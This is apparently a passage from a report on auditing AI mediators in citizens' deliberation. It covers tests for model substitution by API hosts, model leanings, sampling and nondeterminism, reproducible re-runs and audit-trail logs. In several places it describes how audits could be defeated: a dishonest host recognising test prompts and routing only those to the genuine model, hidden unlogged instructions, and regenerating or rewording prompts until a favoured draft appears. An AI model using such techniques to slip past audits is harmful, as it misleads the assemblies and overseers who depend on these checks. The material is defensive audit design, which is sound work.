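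In simulations, the test typically detected an altered model about three times in four (median power 77.4%). In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models as different from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Cai and colleagues had less success with the same test. On smaller models, it caught quantised copies less than a fifth of the time. On a larger model, it did no better than chance when only one answer in five came from the quantised copy, so a host that occasionally substitutes a cheaper copy could easily go undetected.

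A newer method uses much simpler questions. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, asked models to pick an item from a short list, such as a number or a colour. Models have favourites, and these differ from one model to another. The reference answers each of five prompts 1,000 times, and the service under test answers each 50 times. For each prompt, the method computes a chi-squared statistic:

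χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

The expected counts are the average counts we would see if the reference and the service gave each answer at the same rate. Suppose the reference picks the number 7 in 600 of its 1,000 answers, while the service picks it in 20 of 50. At equal rates, the service should have picked it about 30 times. When the answers are grouped into sevens and all others, the statistic is 7.9. If the rates were equal, chance would produce a statistic at least that large about once in 200 tries, a p-value of 0.005.

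Another formula combines the five p-values and gives small ones much more weight. If the other four prompts each had an unremarkable p-value of 0.5, the combined value would be 0.025. The test would still report a mismatch, because the usual cut-off is 0.05.

Miao and colleagues swapped 16 models for one another, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four they studied most closely, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time, and an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents. A mismatch doesn't always mean a different model, because for some models even a small change, such as adding a neutral system prompt, often set off the test. The reviewer therefore needs direct access to the model, without the mediator's prompt. A dishonest service could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the right model.

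Some services also report the probabilities a model gave to possible next words, which can reveal much smaller changes to the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) could detect a single step of further training by sending a one-letter prompt. They sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to commercial endpoints, 189 in all, and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with downloadable weights, which users might expect to stay the same. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is some evidence that a closed model can stay stable for months. Their method cannot show what changed, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned the probabilities it needs.

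On the day the mediator drafts its statements, before anyone is suspicious, an assembly could have an independent person collect the 5,000 reference answers that Miao and colleagues use, which cost less than a dollar for each of the four models they priced. If the provider later pointed the model's name to a different model, a new set of answers would probably differ from the stored ones.

### Leanings under a neutral prompt

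A service can pass all these tests and still slant the statement, because the tests check only that the expected model answered. Even when the prompt requests a neutral summary of 60 opinions, the model has to select which points to treat as typical, which to give a sentence and which to leave out. Its training shapes these choices, and the resulting tendencies are stored in the weights.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured how well models represent minority opinions. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, covers ten questions on technology, social media and public policy. For each question, 300 Americans each wrote an opinion, and five models summarised batches of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then each wrote an opinion on one question, rated one of the 750 summaries and compared it with another. They judged how well the summary represented their view, how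 informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for policymaking.

The researchers used 3,600 of these evaluations to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict such ratings, and kept 900 to test it. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. DeliberationJudge then scored summaries by 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. Average scores ranged from 0.550 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.622 for GPT-5 Mini. Models wrote better summaries when given more opinions, up to about 100, but improved little beyond that.

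For the minority test, the team collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. It asked participants whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. Every model represented those who said yes less well than it represented the other participants. The gap was as much as 0.08 on tariffs, slightly more than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models. On the AI question it was about 0.02.

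People may misjudge how unusual they are, so the researchers also used software to find opinions with rare content, such as one person's argument that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Fewer than 10% of the opinions in either minority group appeared in both the group based on people's own judgment and the one found by software. The rare opinions found by software also scored lower, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The gap was only 0.001 to 0.002 for randomly chosen groups of the same size, so group size does not explain the result.

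The random groups do not rule out a fault in the judge, which might give unusual opinions lower scores however well a summary covers them. Some gap is also reasonable, since a short summary of 1,000 opinions cannot give a view held by three people as much space as one held by 300. Newer models may do better than these 18, which date from 2025 or earlier. The Habermas Machine did not show this weakness, although its researchers used a different measure and much smaller groups. Still, all 18 models showed the same gap, so a council could not remove it by choosing another model from the list.

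### When AI agents join the group

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on what happens when a model's wording circulates among people. The AI agents took part as players, not mediators. Twenty-four players saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of geometric pieces, and each described it in one sentence. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired players at random and showed them each other's sentences. The closer the two sentences were in meaning, the more both players earned. The agents' system prompt gave the rules and told them to maximise their score, but did not suggest how to describe the figure.

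The researchers varied the share of agents. With none, the final descriptions had an average similarity of 0.695. Agreement was 8.0% higher when agents made up an eighth of the group, 23.1% lower at a third and 14.5% lower at a half. At three quarters it recovered to 0.725. The groups with the fewest and the most agents both reached strong agreement, but on very different descriptions:

| Measure of the final descriptions | 12.5% agents | 75% agents |
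|---|---|---|
| Concreteness of the words (1 to 5) | 2.986 | 2.724 |
| Ideas per ten words | 5.419 | 5.321 |
| Comparison with real things (0 to 1) | 0.802 | 0.050 |
| Treatment of the figure as a whole (0 to 1) | 0.685 | 0.353 |
| Description of an action (0 to 1) | 0.385 | 0.000 |

The group with few agents settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with many settled on words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". Nobody had told the agents to use geometric terms. Before any interaction, the agents' descriptions resembled one another much more than people's did, and the agents changed theirs less than people did as the game went on. Chen and colleagues attribute the initial similarity to the agents' shared training.

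The researchers also replaced the model with a smaller one from the same family, keeping agents at a third of the group. Agreement rose from 0.534 to 0.725, and the agents had less influence on the ideas in the final descriptions. This is the most useful result for judging an AI mediator, because the outcome changed with the weights while the instructions stayed neutral. When the researchers kept the original model but told the agents to stick to their own wording, agreement fell by 9.6% and the agents' influence on ideas grew relative to their influence on vocabulary.

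The experiment was small, with one group for each share of agents and the same figure throughout. The group with the most agents had only six people, and agents wrote 18 of its 24 descriptions in every round, so the right-hand column of the table partly reflects the agents' own style. But in groups that were at least a third agents, people moved towards the agents' wording more than the agents moved towards theirs. People in the group with the most agents also agreed less with the final description than people in the group with the fewest.

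Describing a shape is very different from deciding what to do with a school, and a mediator writes a few statements instead of taking part in 40 rounds. But every member of the assembly reads those statements, so any tendency in the mediator's weights can reach them all at once.

A leaning that someone has trained into a model deliberately may not show in ordinary tests at all.

### Comparing models and using published evaluations

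If the log identifies the version and the model is still available, a reviewer can change the model and keep everything else the same. For the school site, the reviewer could give the logged input to the contractor's model and two others, 20 times each to allow for random variation. Suppose the contractor's model opened with housing in 17 of its 20 statements, and the other two in only five and six. The prompt and the opinions could not explain that difference, so the reviewer would have good reason to suspect the weights. If all three models opened with housing about 17 times, the cause could be the prompt, the opinions or a leaning that all three share. DeliberationBank suggests that shared leanings are a real possibility.

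The reviewer would need the provider's permission to benchmark the model. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers either restrict benchmarking or ban competing products in terms that could also cover benchmarking. The council could require its contractor to get permission before the assembly meets.

A reviewer who knows the version can also look up what others have found out about the model. Seven of the nine providers publish numerical safety results, but only Anthropic names the exact snapshot it evaluated, and some of its figures come from other internal versions. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 describes "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not match them to the dated snapshots in the API, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The providers' evaluations mostly concern harmful content and dangerous abilities. A council that wants to know whether a model drops minority views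 would learn more from a study like DeliberationBank, provided the study tested the version the council's contractor used.

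## Sampling settings and whether a result can be reproduced

A reviewer who compares models on the school-site input has to run each one many times, because the same model can open with housing on one run and heritage on the next. Part of this variation is deliberate and controlled by the sampling settings. If the contractor publishes these settings with the full input and the model version, an outside reviewer should be able to reproduce a statement, though this depends partly on hardware details that the contractor may not know. A reviewer can also learn things from a hundred varied statements that they couldn't learn from an identical copy of one.

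### How a model picks the next word

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score, z, for every token in its vocabulary. Software then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Here p_i is the probability of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the high-scoring tokens, and a temperature above 1 shifts it towards the others.

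Suppose the school-site mediator has only two plausible first words. "Families" scores 2 and begins the sentence about the housing waiting list. "Four" scores 1 and begins the sentence about the four generations who learned to read in the building. At T = 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39 and 2.72, so "Families" has a probability of 7.39/10.11, or 73%. At T = 0.5, the scores double to 4 and 2, which raises the probability of "Families" to 88%.

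| Temperature | "Families" | "Four" | Chance that none of 16 drafts opens with "Four" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 13% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 2% | 75% |

The last column assumes sixteen independent drafts, as in the Habermas Machine. At a temperature of 0.25, the reward model would usually receive sixteen statements about housing and none about heritage, so a low temperature is less cautious than it sounds. The contractor makes a framing decision when it sets the temperature, even if it considers the setting technical.

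At a temperature of 0, the formula would divide by zero. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that software usually treats 0 as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. Two other common settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With a temperature of 0.25, a top-p of 0.95 would rule out "Four", because "Families" alone has a probability of 98%.

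A contractor may honestly publish sampling settings that the model never used. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the service ignores any custom temperature, top-k or top-p sent to that model. Google now tells developers to remove all three from requests to its newer Flash models. Claude Sonnet 5 also ignores them, without returning an error, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A log that lists "temperature 0" for such a model records only what the contractor requested. Sensemaker uses Gemini by default, so a council could easily have this problem. The log should note whether the provider applied each setting, and should leave the value blank if nobody outside the provider knows it.

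### What a seed fixes

The software chooses between "Families" and "Four" by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. At T = 1, it can assign the range from 0 to 0.73 to "Families" and the rest to "Four". A draw of 0.41 then produces the housing sentence, and a draw of 0.80 produces the heritage sentence.

The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a fixed calculation whose results look random. The seed is its starting point, so the same seed always gives the same series of numbers. The same seed can still give different text if the other settings change. For example, a draw of 0.80 gives "Four" at T = 1 but "Families" at T = 0.5, where "Families" covers everything up to 0.88.

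Hydari and Iqbal explain why the same seed should produce the same text. Two copies of a model with the same weights, input, settings and seed compute the same probabilities for the first token, and the same draw picks the same token. Each copy adds that token to its input, so the inputs still match at the second step and at every later one. Their tutorial includes code for trying this with two copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on an ordinary processor.

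The proof depends on equal inputs giving exactly equal scores, and it covers only what happens inside the model. If the mediator looked something up on the web, the page may have changed since, so the reviewer needs the saved documents as well as the seed. The contractor could also have tried several seeds and kept the one whose draft it liked. Publishing the seed doesn't rule this out unless somebody else, or a public lottery, fixed it beforehand.

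### Why identical settings can still give different text

Even at temperature 0, where no random draw takes place, repeated requests to a commercial model often produce different text. The differences start with rounding, because computers store numbers to a limited number of digits and the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

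In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The correct total was zero, but the computer produced 102 different answers.

Thinking Machines Lab found that, when running language models, the order of additions usually varies because of batching. A server processes requests from many customers together, and the size of the batch affects how the software groups its additions. Exactly the same set of requests would give the same results again, but no single customer controls what the others send. The last decimal places of the school-site calculation may therefore depend on how busy the service was that afternoon. Many engineers had assumed that the order varies because graphics chips do thousands of calculations at once and the parts finish unpredictably, which the lab found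 to be mostly wrong for running language models. When it repeated one large multiplication a thousand times on the same chip, every result matched to the last digit.

Differences this small matter only when two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and one more ingredient. If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a slight change in rounding can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different word, and the two texts may never match again.

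To see how often answers differ at temperature 0, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The lab got 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

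A group statement of 120 words gives the texts much less room to diverge. But many current models first generate a long passage of reasoning, also token by token. Two runs could diverge during that reasoning and begin the visible answer with different plans.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens varied between runs. They tested four open models with 8 to 12 billion weights on four kinds of chip, including one from Huawei. They repeated each configuration 50 times, batching each test question with a changing set of other questions. For about 90% of the tokens, the range in probability was less than 0.01%, and for roughly 1% it reached 5%.

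The large changes were in tokens with probabilities from about 0.1 to 0.9. The scores varied by similar amounts across the whole range, but under the temperature formula this variation has less effect on the probabilities when one token is nearly certain. With two candidate tokens at T = 1, a small change δ in the gap between their scores changes the probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ at p = 0.5 and about 0.01δ at p = 0.99. Larger batches increased the variation, while the maker of the chip and the size of the model made little difference. The tests used only one chip at a time and models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the figures may be higher for a big service.

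This is awkward for a mediator because the noise is greatest at the start of a statement, where several openings may be plausible and the framing is chosen. Later in a statement about housing, the word after "waiting" is almost certainly "list", and rounding will not change it. Fu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities from a single run could show how exposed a text is to this noise, without hundreds of repeats. If the provider reports them, the contractor could add the leading alternatives for the first few words to the log. Members who saw "Families" at 51% and "Four" at 49% would understand that the two openings had been almost equally likely.

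### The cost of an exact repeat

The solution is to do the additions in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations that involve long sums. One of them, attention, combines information from earlier tokens. For a text of 1,000 tokens, standard software might split the sum into four parts of 250, or into a different number of parts when the server's load changes. The rewritten version always uses parts of 256, with the remaining 232 tokens in the last part. With these "batch-invariant" routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

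They were also slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds on standard software, 55 seconds on the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the lab improved the attention routine. SGLang, an open-source program for running models, soon added a deterministic mode built on this work, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes.

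Thinking Machines Lab's matrix multiplication lost about 20% of the standard routine's speed, but *LLM-42* (2026) later reported a 63% loss on other hardware. When one request in a batch needed exactly repeatable output, the whole batch also had to use the slower routines, which cut the server's output by 56%. The LLM-42 system avoids this by generating text at full speed, then checking only the requests that need repeatable output and rolling back where the check fails. In tests for *CoRun* (2026), a competing system, this approach worked well when few requests needed checking, but it was slower than both CoRun and the batch-invariant routines when all of them did.

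Reproducing a result also takes more than exact arithmetic. *Vosti* (2026) points out that a server may split a long prompt into pieces, reuse stored computations from an earlier request or guess several tokens ahead. Each of these shortcuts can change the result unless engineers design it not to.

The slowdown hardly matters for an assembly, because the school-site mediator writes only a few dozen short statements and nobody would mind if they took 42 seconds instead of 26. It may be harder to find a commercial provider that offers deterministic inference. According to *LLM-42*, operators mostly use it for debugging and verification, perhaps because it is slower.

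A contractor using downloadable weights can do without the special routines by processing one request at a time on its own machine, which keeps the batch size constant. Thinking Machines Lab warns that a different type of chip or different software versions can change the numbers, so the reviewer would need to match both, and the log should list them.

### When exact re-runs agree but small edits change the decision

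If the contractor does all this and a reviewer's re-run matches the school-site statement exactly, the reviewer has good evidence that the published input and settings can produce the published text. The match is very little evidence of whether a slightly different input would have led to the same decision.

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, tested this with groups of AI agents. Five copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, debated a policy question for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent read the scenario and a selection of earlier arguments, wrote a new argument and stated how strongly it favoured each of three options. The researchers ran the debate on one chip with greedy decoding and fixed seeds, and exact re-runs were identical throughout.

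The team then changed only the wording or formatting of the scenarios. Each of the 12 scenarios, on subjects such as immigration, health and climate, had 20 versions: the original, ten rephrasings written by an AI, and nine that differed only in formatting. The team checked by hand that every version kept the same facts, numbers and options. Debates on different versions of the same scenario differed from the start, and in almost all the scenarios they drifted further apart as the rounds went on. The edits often changed the final recommendation. When the agents gave a single independent judgment without debating, the decision was usually less sensitive to the edits.

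A second set of experiments used commercial models at temperature 0 and kept the wording unchanged. The researchers measured the average distance between the group preferences in repeated runs. On one health scenario, the distance grew by about 2.2% a round for five copies of GPT-4.1-mini, and by about 9.9% a round for a group that mixed models from four companies. At those rates, it would grow to about 1.5 times and 5 times its size, respectively, between the third round and the twentieth. Giving the agents roles, such as chair, made the single-model group less stable and the mixed group more stable, so mixing models does not always make a group less stable. Showing agents three earlier arguments instead of 15 slowed the growth in distance in all four scenarios where the researchers tried it.

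The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, revised its statement once, using critiques written by people, so errors had far fewer chances to grow than in a 20-round debate among small models. But any mediator that feeds its first statement into the second round has some of the same feedback, and organisers who add rounds to polish the statement may also make the process less stable.

An exact re-run can reproduce a result that depended on arbitrary details of the input, so a reviewer should also make changes that ought not to matter. For the school site, these could include writing "old school" instead of "former school" in the question, or shuffling the 60 opinions, which the software lists in an arbitrary order. If heritage comes first in 19 of 20 such versions, the council can have some confidence in the framing. If heritage comes first in seven, housing in seven and money in six, the ballot's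 opening depended on arbitrary details of wording or order.

### Reproducing the range of outcomes

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three standards that people often call reproducibility. Bitwise determinism requires identical output every time. Distributional reproducibility requires each kind of outcome to occur about as often as before, although individual runs differ. Semantic stability requires the meaning to stay the same when the words change.

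Some argue strongly against making identical output the default, because a language model assigns probabilities to many possible texts, and a system that always returns the same one hides the rest, including rare but dangerous answers. They accept that bitwise determinism is valuable for debugging and some scientific audits. A deliberation log is a good candidate for that exception, because checking for an exact match can reveal a missing instruction or a wrong setting. But a council that wants to know which other statements its members might have received needs the distribution of possible outputs.

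The distribution is also easier to obtain. If batching moves the chance of a housing opening from 60% to 62%, a reviewer's exact re-run may fail, but the distribution stays almost the same. A contractor that uses a closed model on a busy commercial service can therefore still offer a meaningful re-run, as long as the model version is available.

Suppose a reviewer repeats the school-site process many times and sorts the winning statements by which consideration comes first. Housing comes first in 60% of the re-runs, public money in 30% and heritage in 10%. The statement that the assembly received opened with heritage, and the hall won with 33 votes.

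These percentages have to come from repeating the whole process, including the reward model and the voting rule. If 10% of individual drafts open with heritage, there is an 81% chance that at least one of sixteen does, and the reward model may rank that draft first for good reason. A reviewer who repeated only the drafting would call the result unusual when it might be typical of the whole process.

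The number of re-runs also affects how precisely the reviewer can estimate how often a framing appears. A framing with a true rate of 10% has a 12% chance of never appearing in 20 re-runs. If a framing appears ten times in 100 re-runs, that count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Some openings will mention two considerations in the same sentence, so the reviewer also needs a written rule for sorting the statements, preferably applied by someone who does not know which framing the assembly received.

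### One unlikely framing, and five in a row

The 10% is weak evidence that the contractor cheated, although a member who wanted homes might draw that conclusion. If 50 towns used honest mediators with the same odds, about five would receive the heritage statement.

For example, suppose an instruction missing from the published log would have raised the chance of a heritage opening from 10% to 60%, making it six times as likely. A reviewer who thought there was a 1% chance of such an instruction before seeing the heritage opening should now put it at about 6%. That might justify asking the contractor a few questions, but not making an accusation.

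Now suppose the same contractor runs five assemblies on unrelated subjects: the school site, a bus route, library hours, a flood wall and the town's market. Before each one, council officers recorded the option they preferred. All five times, the assembly received a framing that favoured the officers' option and that appears in only 10% of re-runs. If the published process was the real one, the probability is

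0.1^5 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. If a hidden instruction raised the chance to 60% each time, it is

0.6^5 = 0.078

The pattern is almost 7,800 times as likely with the instruction as without it. If the only possible explanations are chance and a hidden instruction of this kind, the reviewer who started at 1% should now be nearly 99% sure of the instruction. For practical purposes, the five results prove that the published process does not explain what the assemblies received.

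A dishonest contractor would not succeed every time, however. Even with the hidden instruction, all five statements would lean the same way in only 8% of cases, so a reviewer who waited for a perfect run would miss most of the cheating. A lower threshold catches more of it and still rarely accuses an honest contractor:

| Statements that favour the officers' option | Published process is genuine | Hidden instruction |
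|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 68% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 34% |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 8% |

For the calculation to be valid, the reviewer has to say in advance what counts as a tilt and include every assembly the contractor ran. In 50 honest assemblies, about five would favour the officers in this way, and anyone who picked out those five could produce the same figure of one in 100,000. The subjects should be unrelated because an innocent gap in the log, such as a planning document that someone forgot to save, could affect several questions about land but would be unlikely to affect one about library hours as well. The contractor must also use a fresh seed for each assembly, since a repeated seed gives the same draws and the results would no longer be independent.

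This test detects only mismatches between the published record and what happened. If the slant comes from the published prompt or the model's weights, it will appear in every re-run too, and the favoured framing will look normal. The test also cannot show what caused a mismatch, which could be an unlogged instruction, a different model or an employee who regenerated the statement until a preferred draft appeared.

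### Grossi's case for easy replication

A reviewer needs computers, money and time to re-run an assembly a hundred times. Davide Grossi, who studies AI and collective decisions at the University of Groningen, thinks democracy needs something simpler. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026), he takes transparency to mean that people can easily replicate the process behind a decision. In his view, language models fail this test even when the random seeds are known, because the calculation behind each output involves trillions of hidden parameters. He argues that a calculation nobody can replicate in practice can't be justified to the people it affects, and that this could undermine the legitimacy of a high-stakes decision.

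He would therefore often choose a simpler algorithm even if it did the job less well. One of his examples is picking a few comments to represent everyone's views. Suppose 45 members of the school-site assembly approve of two comments about heritage, the other 15 approve of one about housing, and there is room to display two comments. A coverage rule counts the members who approve of at least one displayed comment, so it picks one heritage comment and the housing comment, which together cover all 60 members. A different rule gives each member one point for a first approved comment and half a point for a second. The two heritage comments then score 67.5 and the mixed pair only 60, so the housing comment is not displayed.

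Anyone who has the votes can check both results by hand. A replicable rule isn't automatically neutral, since the choice between the two rules in this example decides whether housing is mentioned. But members can see that choice and argue about it before the vote.

Grossi's reason for ruling out language models is weaker than his preference for simple rules. A model's number of parameters does not stop anyone repeating a calculation, because a computer does the arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab ran a model with 235 billion weights 1,000 times and got identical output each time, and Shimao and colleagues repeated whole debates exactly. Both results required access to the weights and control over the machine. Results from a closed model are hard to reproduce because the company keeps the weights private and controls how its servers run, which would be just as much of an obstacle with a small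 model.

Grossi's argument is stronger if it rests on the word "easily". A member can recount the votes for three comments by hand. Repeating a run of a very large model takes expensive hardware and someone who knows how to configure it, so most members would have to trust an expert. They already do this in other parts of public life, but Grossi is right that it is a different kind of transparency from members checking the result themselves.

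Repeating a calculation also doesn't justify it. Since reading the weights doesn't help, Hatta concludes that the only available audit is to check that the claimed inputs produce the claimed outputs. Deterministic inference makes that check possible. If the rest of the log is genuine, the school-site assembly could use the check to confirm that no one had altered the statement after the model wrote it, but the check would not give members a reason to put heritage before housing. Grossi treats replication as necessary for justification, though even a perfect re-run isn't sufficient.

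He doesn't compare the AI mediator with a human facilitator, and that comparison makes his case harder to argue. A professional who opens the discussion with heritage can't forget the meeting and run it again, let alone do so a hundred times with the opinions in a different order. An AI mediator with a complete log is easier to replicate than the person it replaces. If legitimacy required easy replication, no assembly with a human facilitator would be legitimate, including those that councils now treat as models.

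A defender of Grossi could reply that members can question a facilitator during the meeting, and that a facilitator has a reputation to lose. A facilitator's habits also affect only one room, while a popular model's could affect hundreds of assemblies. These are good reasons to be stricter with the model, but they concern accountability and scale, and replication alone would not address either. Grossi is also writing about platforms with tens of thousands of users, where he considers manual moderation infeasible. The realistic alternative to a language model there is a simpler algorithm, which is easier to check.

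The rules Grossi describes can be used to choose and rank comments, but not to write a joint statement. A council could still publish one of these counting rules and use it to determine whether housing, money or heritage comes first in the statement, since that order decided the school-site vote. Any member could check the result by hand, and the model would only write the sentences in that order.

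## Logs of every draft, including the rejected ones

A reviewer can re-run the published process to estimate how often it would produce each framing, but re-runs don't show how many times the contractor ran the mediator before accepting a statement. For that, the reviewer needs a log that the contractor kept at the time, with every draft, including the rejected ones.

### One entry, field by field

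Engineers call such a record an audit trail. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a dated, ordered log that links technical events, such as a change of prompt, to the decisions people made about them. In one scenario, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Without a trail, the bank's staff have to search configuration files, tracking tools and old emails to work out which model and prompt were in use.

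In their design, every event has an identifier, a time, a type, and the person or program responsible. A human decision, even a waiver (permission to skip a normal check), also needs a named owner and a stated reason.

For the school site, the entry behind the statement on the ballot might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Revised statement, entry 345 (run 22, draft 9 of 16) |
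| Reason for this run | Started by hand; no reason given |
| Time | 12 September 2026, 14:32:07 |
| Full input | System prompt, version 3; 60 opinions; first statement; 57 critiques; four-page council briefing (complete text attached) |
| Model version | mediator-large-2026-07-02, copied from the provider's response |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1, applied; seed not available from the provider |
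| Draft | "Four generations of the town learned to read in this building..." (118 words, full text attached) |
| Scores | Reward model version 2; 60 predicted scores attached; ranked first of 16 by the Schulze method |
| Human edits | 16:10, contractor's project manager. Before: "Many members want homes for families on the waiting list." After: "Some members also mention housing." Reason: "to fit the ballot paper" |
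| Approval | 16:25, council's assembly officer, for use on the ballot. Reason: "clear and positive" |

The contractor can store the full input once and refer to it from all sixteen drafts in a run. It should also log failed calls. Jigsaw's Sensemaker automatically retries when it fails to sort a comment, and without a record of the failure, a harmless retry looks the same as a rejected draft.

Ojewale and colleagues would store less text than this. To protect privacy and save space, their software records a hash of each request and response, with an optional short preview. That makes sense for a bank with a huge number of customer chats, but an assembly needs the full text, because nobody can tell from a hash whether a rejected draft opened with housing or heritage.

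### Drafting until the preferred one appears

The first two rows of the entry should worry a reviewer most. Someone ran the whole process 22 times and didn't say why.

Suppose that person wanted heritage first, and that heritage wins 10% of runs, as in the earlier example. The chance that it loses all 22 is 0.9^22, or just under 10%. The chance that it wins at least once is therefore

1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90

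The calculation is the same for a simpler mediator that writes one draft at a time, if each draft has a 10% chance of opening with heritage. Rarer framings take more patience, but not much more money:

| Chance of the framing per attempt | Average attempts until it appears | Attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 7 |
| 10% | 10 | 22 |
| 1% | 100 | 230 |

Even 230 runs of sixteen drafts come to only 3,680 short statements, which a modern server could generate in minutes. Legitimate tools for producing repeated drafts already exist. Sensemaker, for instance, comes with a program that repeats the summary several times and puts all the versions in one file. Jigsaw offers it for testing consistency, but an operator could also read through the versions and publish a favourite.

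None of the other disclosures would expose this, because the accepted statement did come from the published prompt, model and settings. If the provider supports seeds, a re-run with the published seed would reproduce it. A hundred fresh re-runs would put heritage at about 10%, and a reviewer should treat a single 10% result as weak evidence.

With the full log, the reviewer can read the 21 winning statements that the contractor discarded. Say 14 of them opened with housing and seven with public money. If the contractor restarted because the statements were too long or contained errors, the discarded ones should show those faults. If they look as good as the accepted one, the contractor needs to explain why it rejected them. Someone choosing among the 22 winners without regard to the opening would have had a 1 in 22 chance (4.5%) of picking the accepted statement, the only one that opened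 with heritage.

It is a problem if a person can order unlimited runs and decide when to stop. Sixteen drafts within one run are acceptable in themselves, because a published rule chooses among them. A council can prevent unlimited runs by agreeing beforehand to use the first run that finishes and listing the faults that justify another. The log then lets anyone check that the contractor kept to the agreement.

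A contractor can also keep the number of runs low and vary the prompt instead. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) is named for the practice of rewording a prompt until the output supports the conclusion someone wanted, and compares it to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different statistical analyses until one gives a significant result.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how easily a researcher can get a desired result by choosing the model and prompt. They gave 18 models 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science studies, such as classifying texts by political ideology, and worded each prompt in several ways. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Where there was no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant result 94.4% of the time. Where there was a real difference, some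 combination reversed its direction in 68.3% of cases. They concluded that an outsider could hardly tell a manipulated analysis from an honest one afterwards.

These percentages concern statistical significance, not the opening of a group statement, so they don't apply to mediators. But the remedy Baumann and colleagues recommend still applies, which is to register the model and prompt in advance and report every combination tried. A deliberation log should therefore include abandoned prompts and models, with the drafts they produced.

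They also found that honest researchers often reach wrong conclusions by accident. With the best models they tested, a reasonable choice of prompt and model led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses. If a log shows a single clean run, the contractor didn't pick a favorite from several recorded drafts, but the choice of wording may still have been lucky or unlucky.

### Contributions that never reached the model

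The sample entry lists 57 critiques from an assembly of 60. Three members may have had nothing to add, or the software may have lost what they wrote. To find out, a reviewer needs to compare the full input with a list of everything members submitted.

In large consultations, the gap between the statements submitted and those kept can be wide. About ten days before the Bowling Green consultation closed, residents had submitted about 5,500 statements, and nearly 3,500 remained after moderation, as Horowitz reported in *BG 2050* (2025). Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* gives a final total of 3,940 ideas. Moderators had removed statements mainly for redundancy. That is a sensible reason, but two statements that look redundant to a moderator may differ in a way that matters to the people who wrote them. For example, a moderator could easily keep only one of "keep the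 school building" and "keep the school building if the roof is safe". A reviewer could check such decisions only if the log kept the removed statements and the reason for each removal.

A European project shows how to do this automatically. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable by Design*, analysed 4,322 responses to a European Commission consultation on consumer protection online. Their software sent short web-form responses straight to the model but filtered the paragraphs of longer PDF documents, using the formula

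score = 0.55ℓ + 0.45α − 0.35δ

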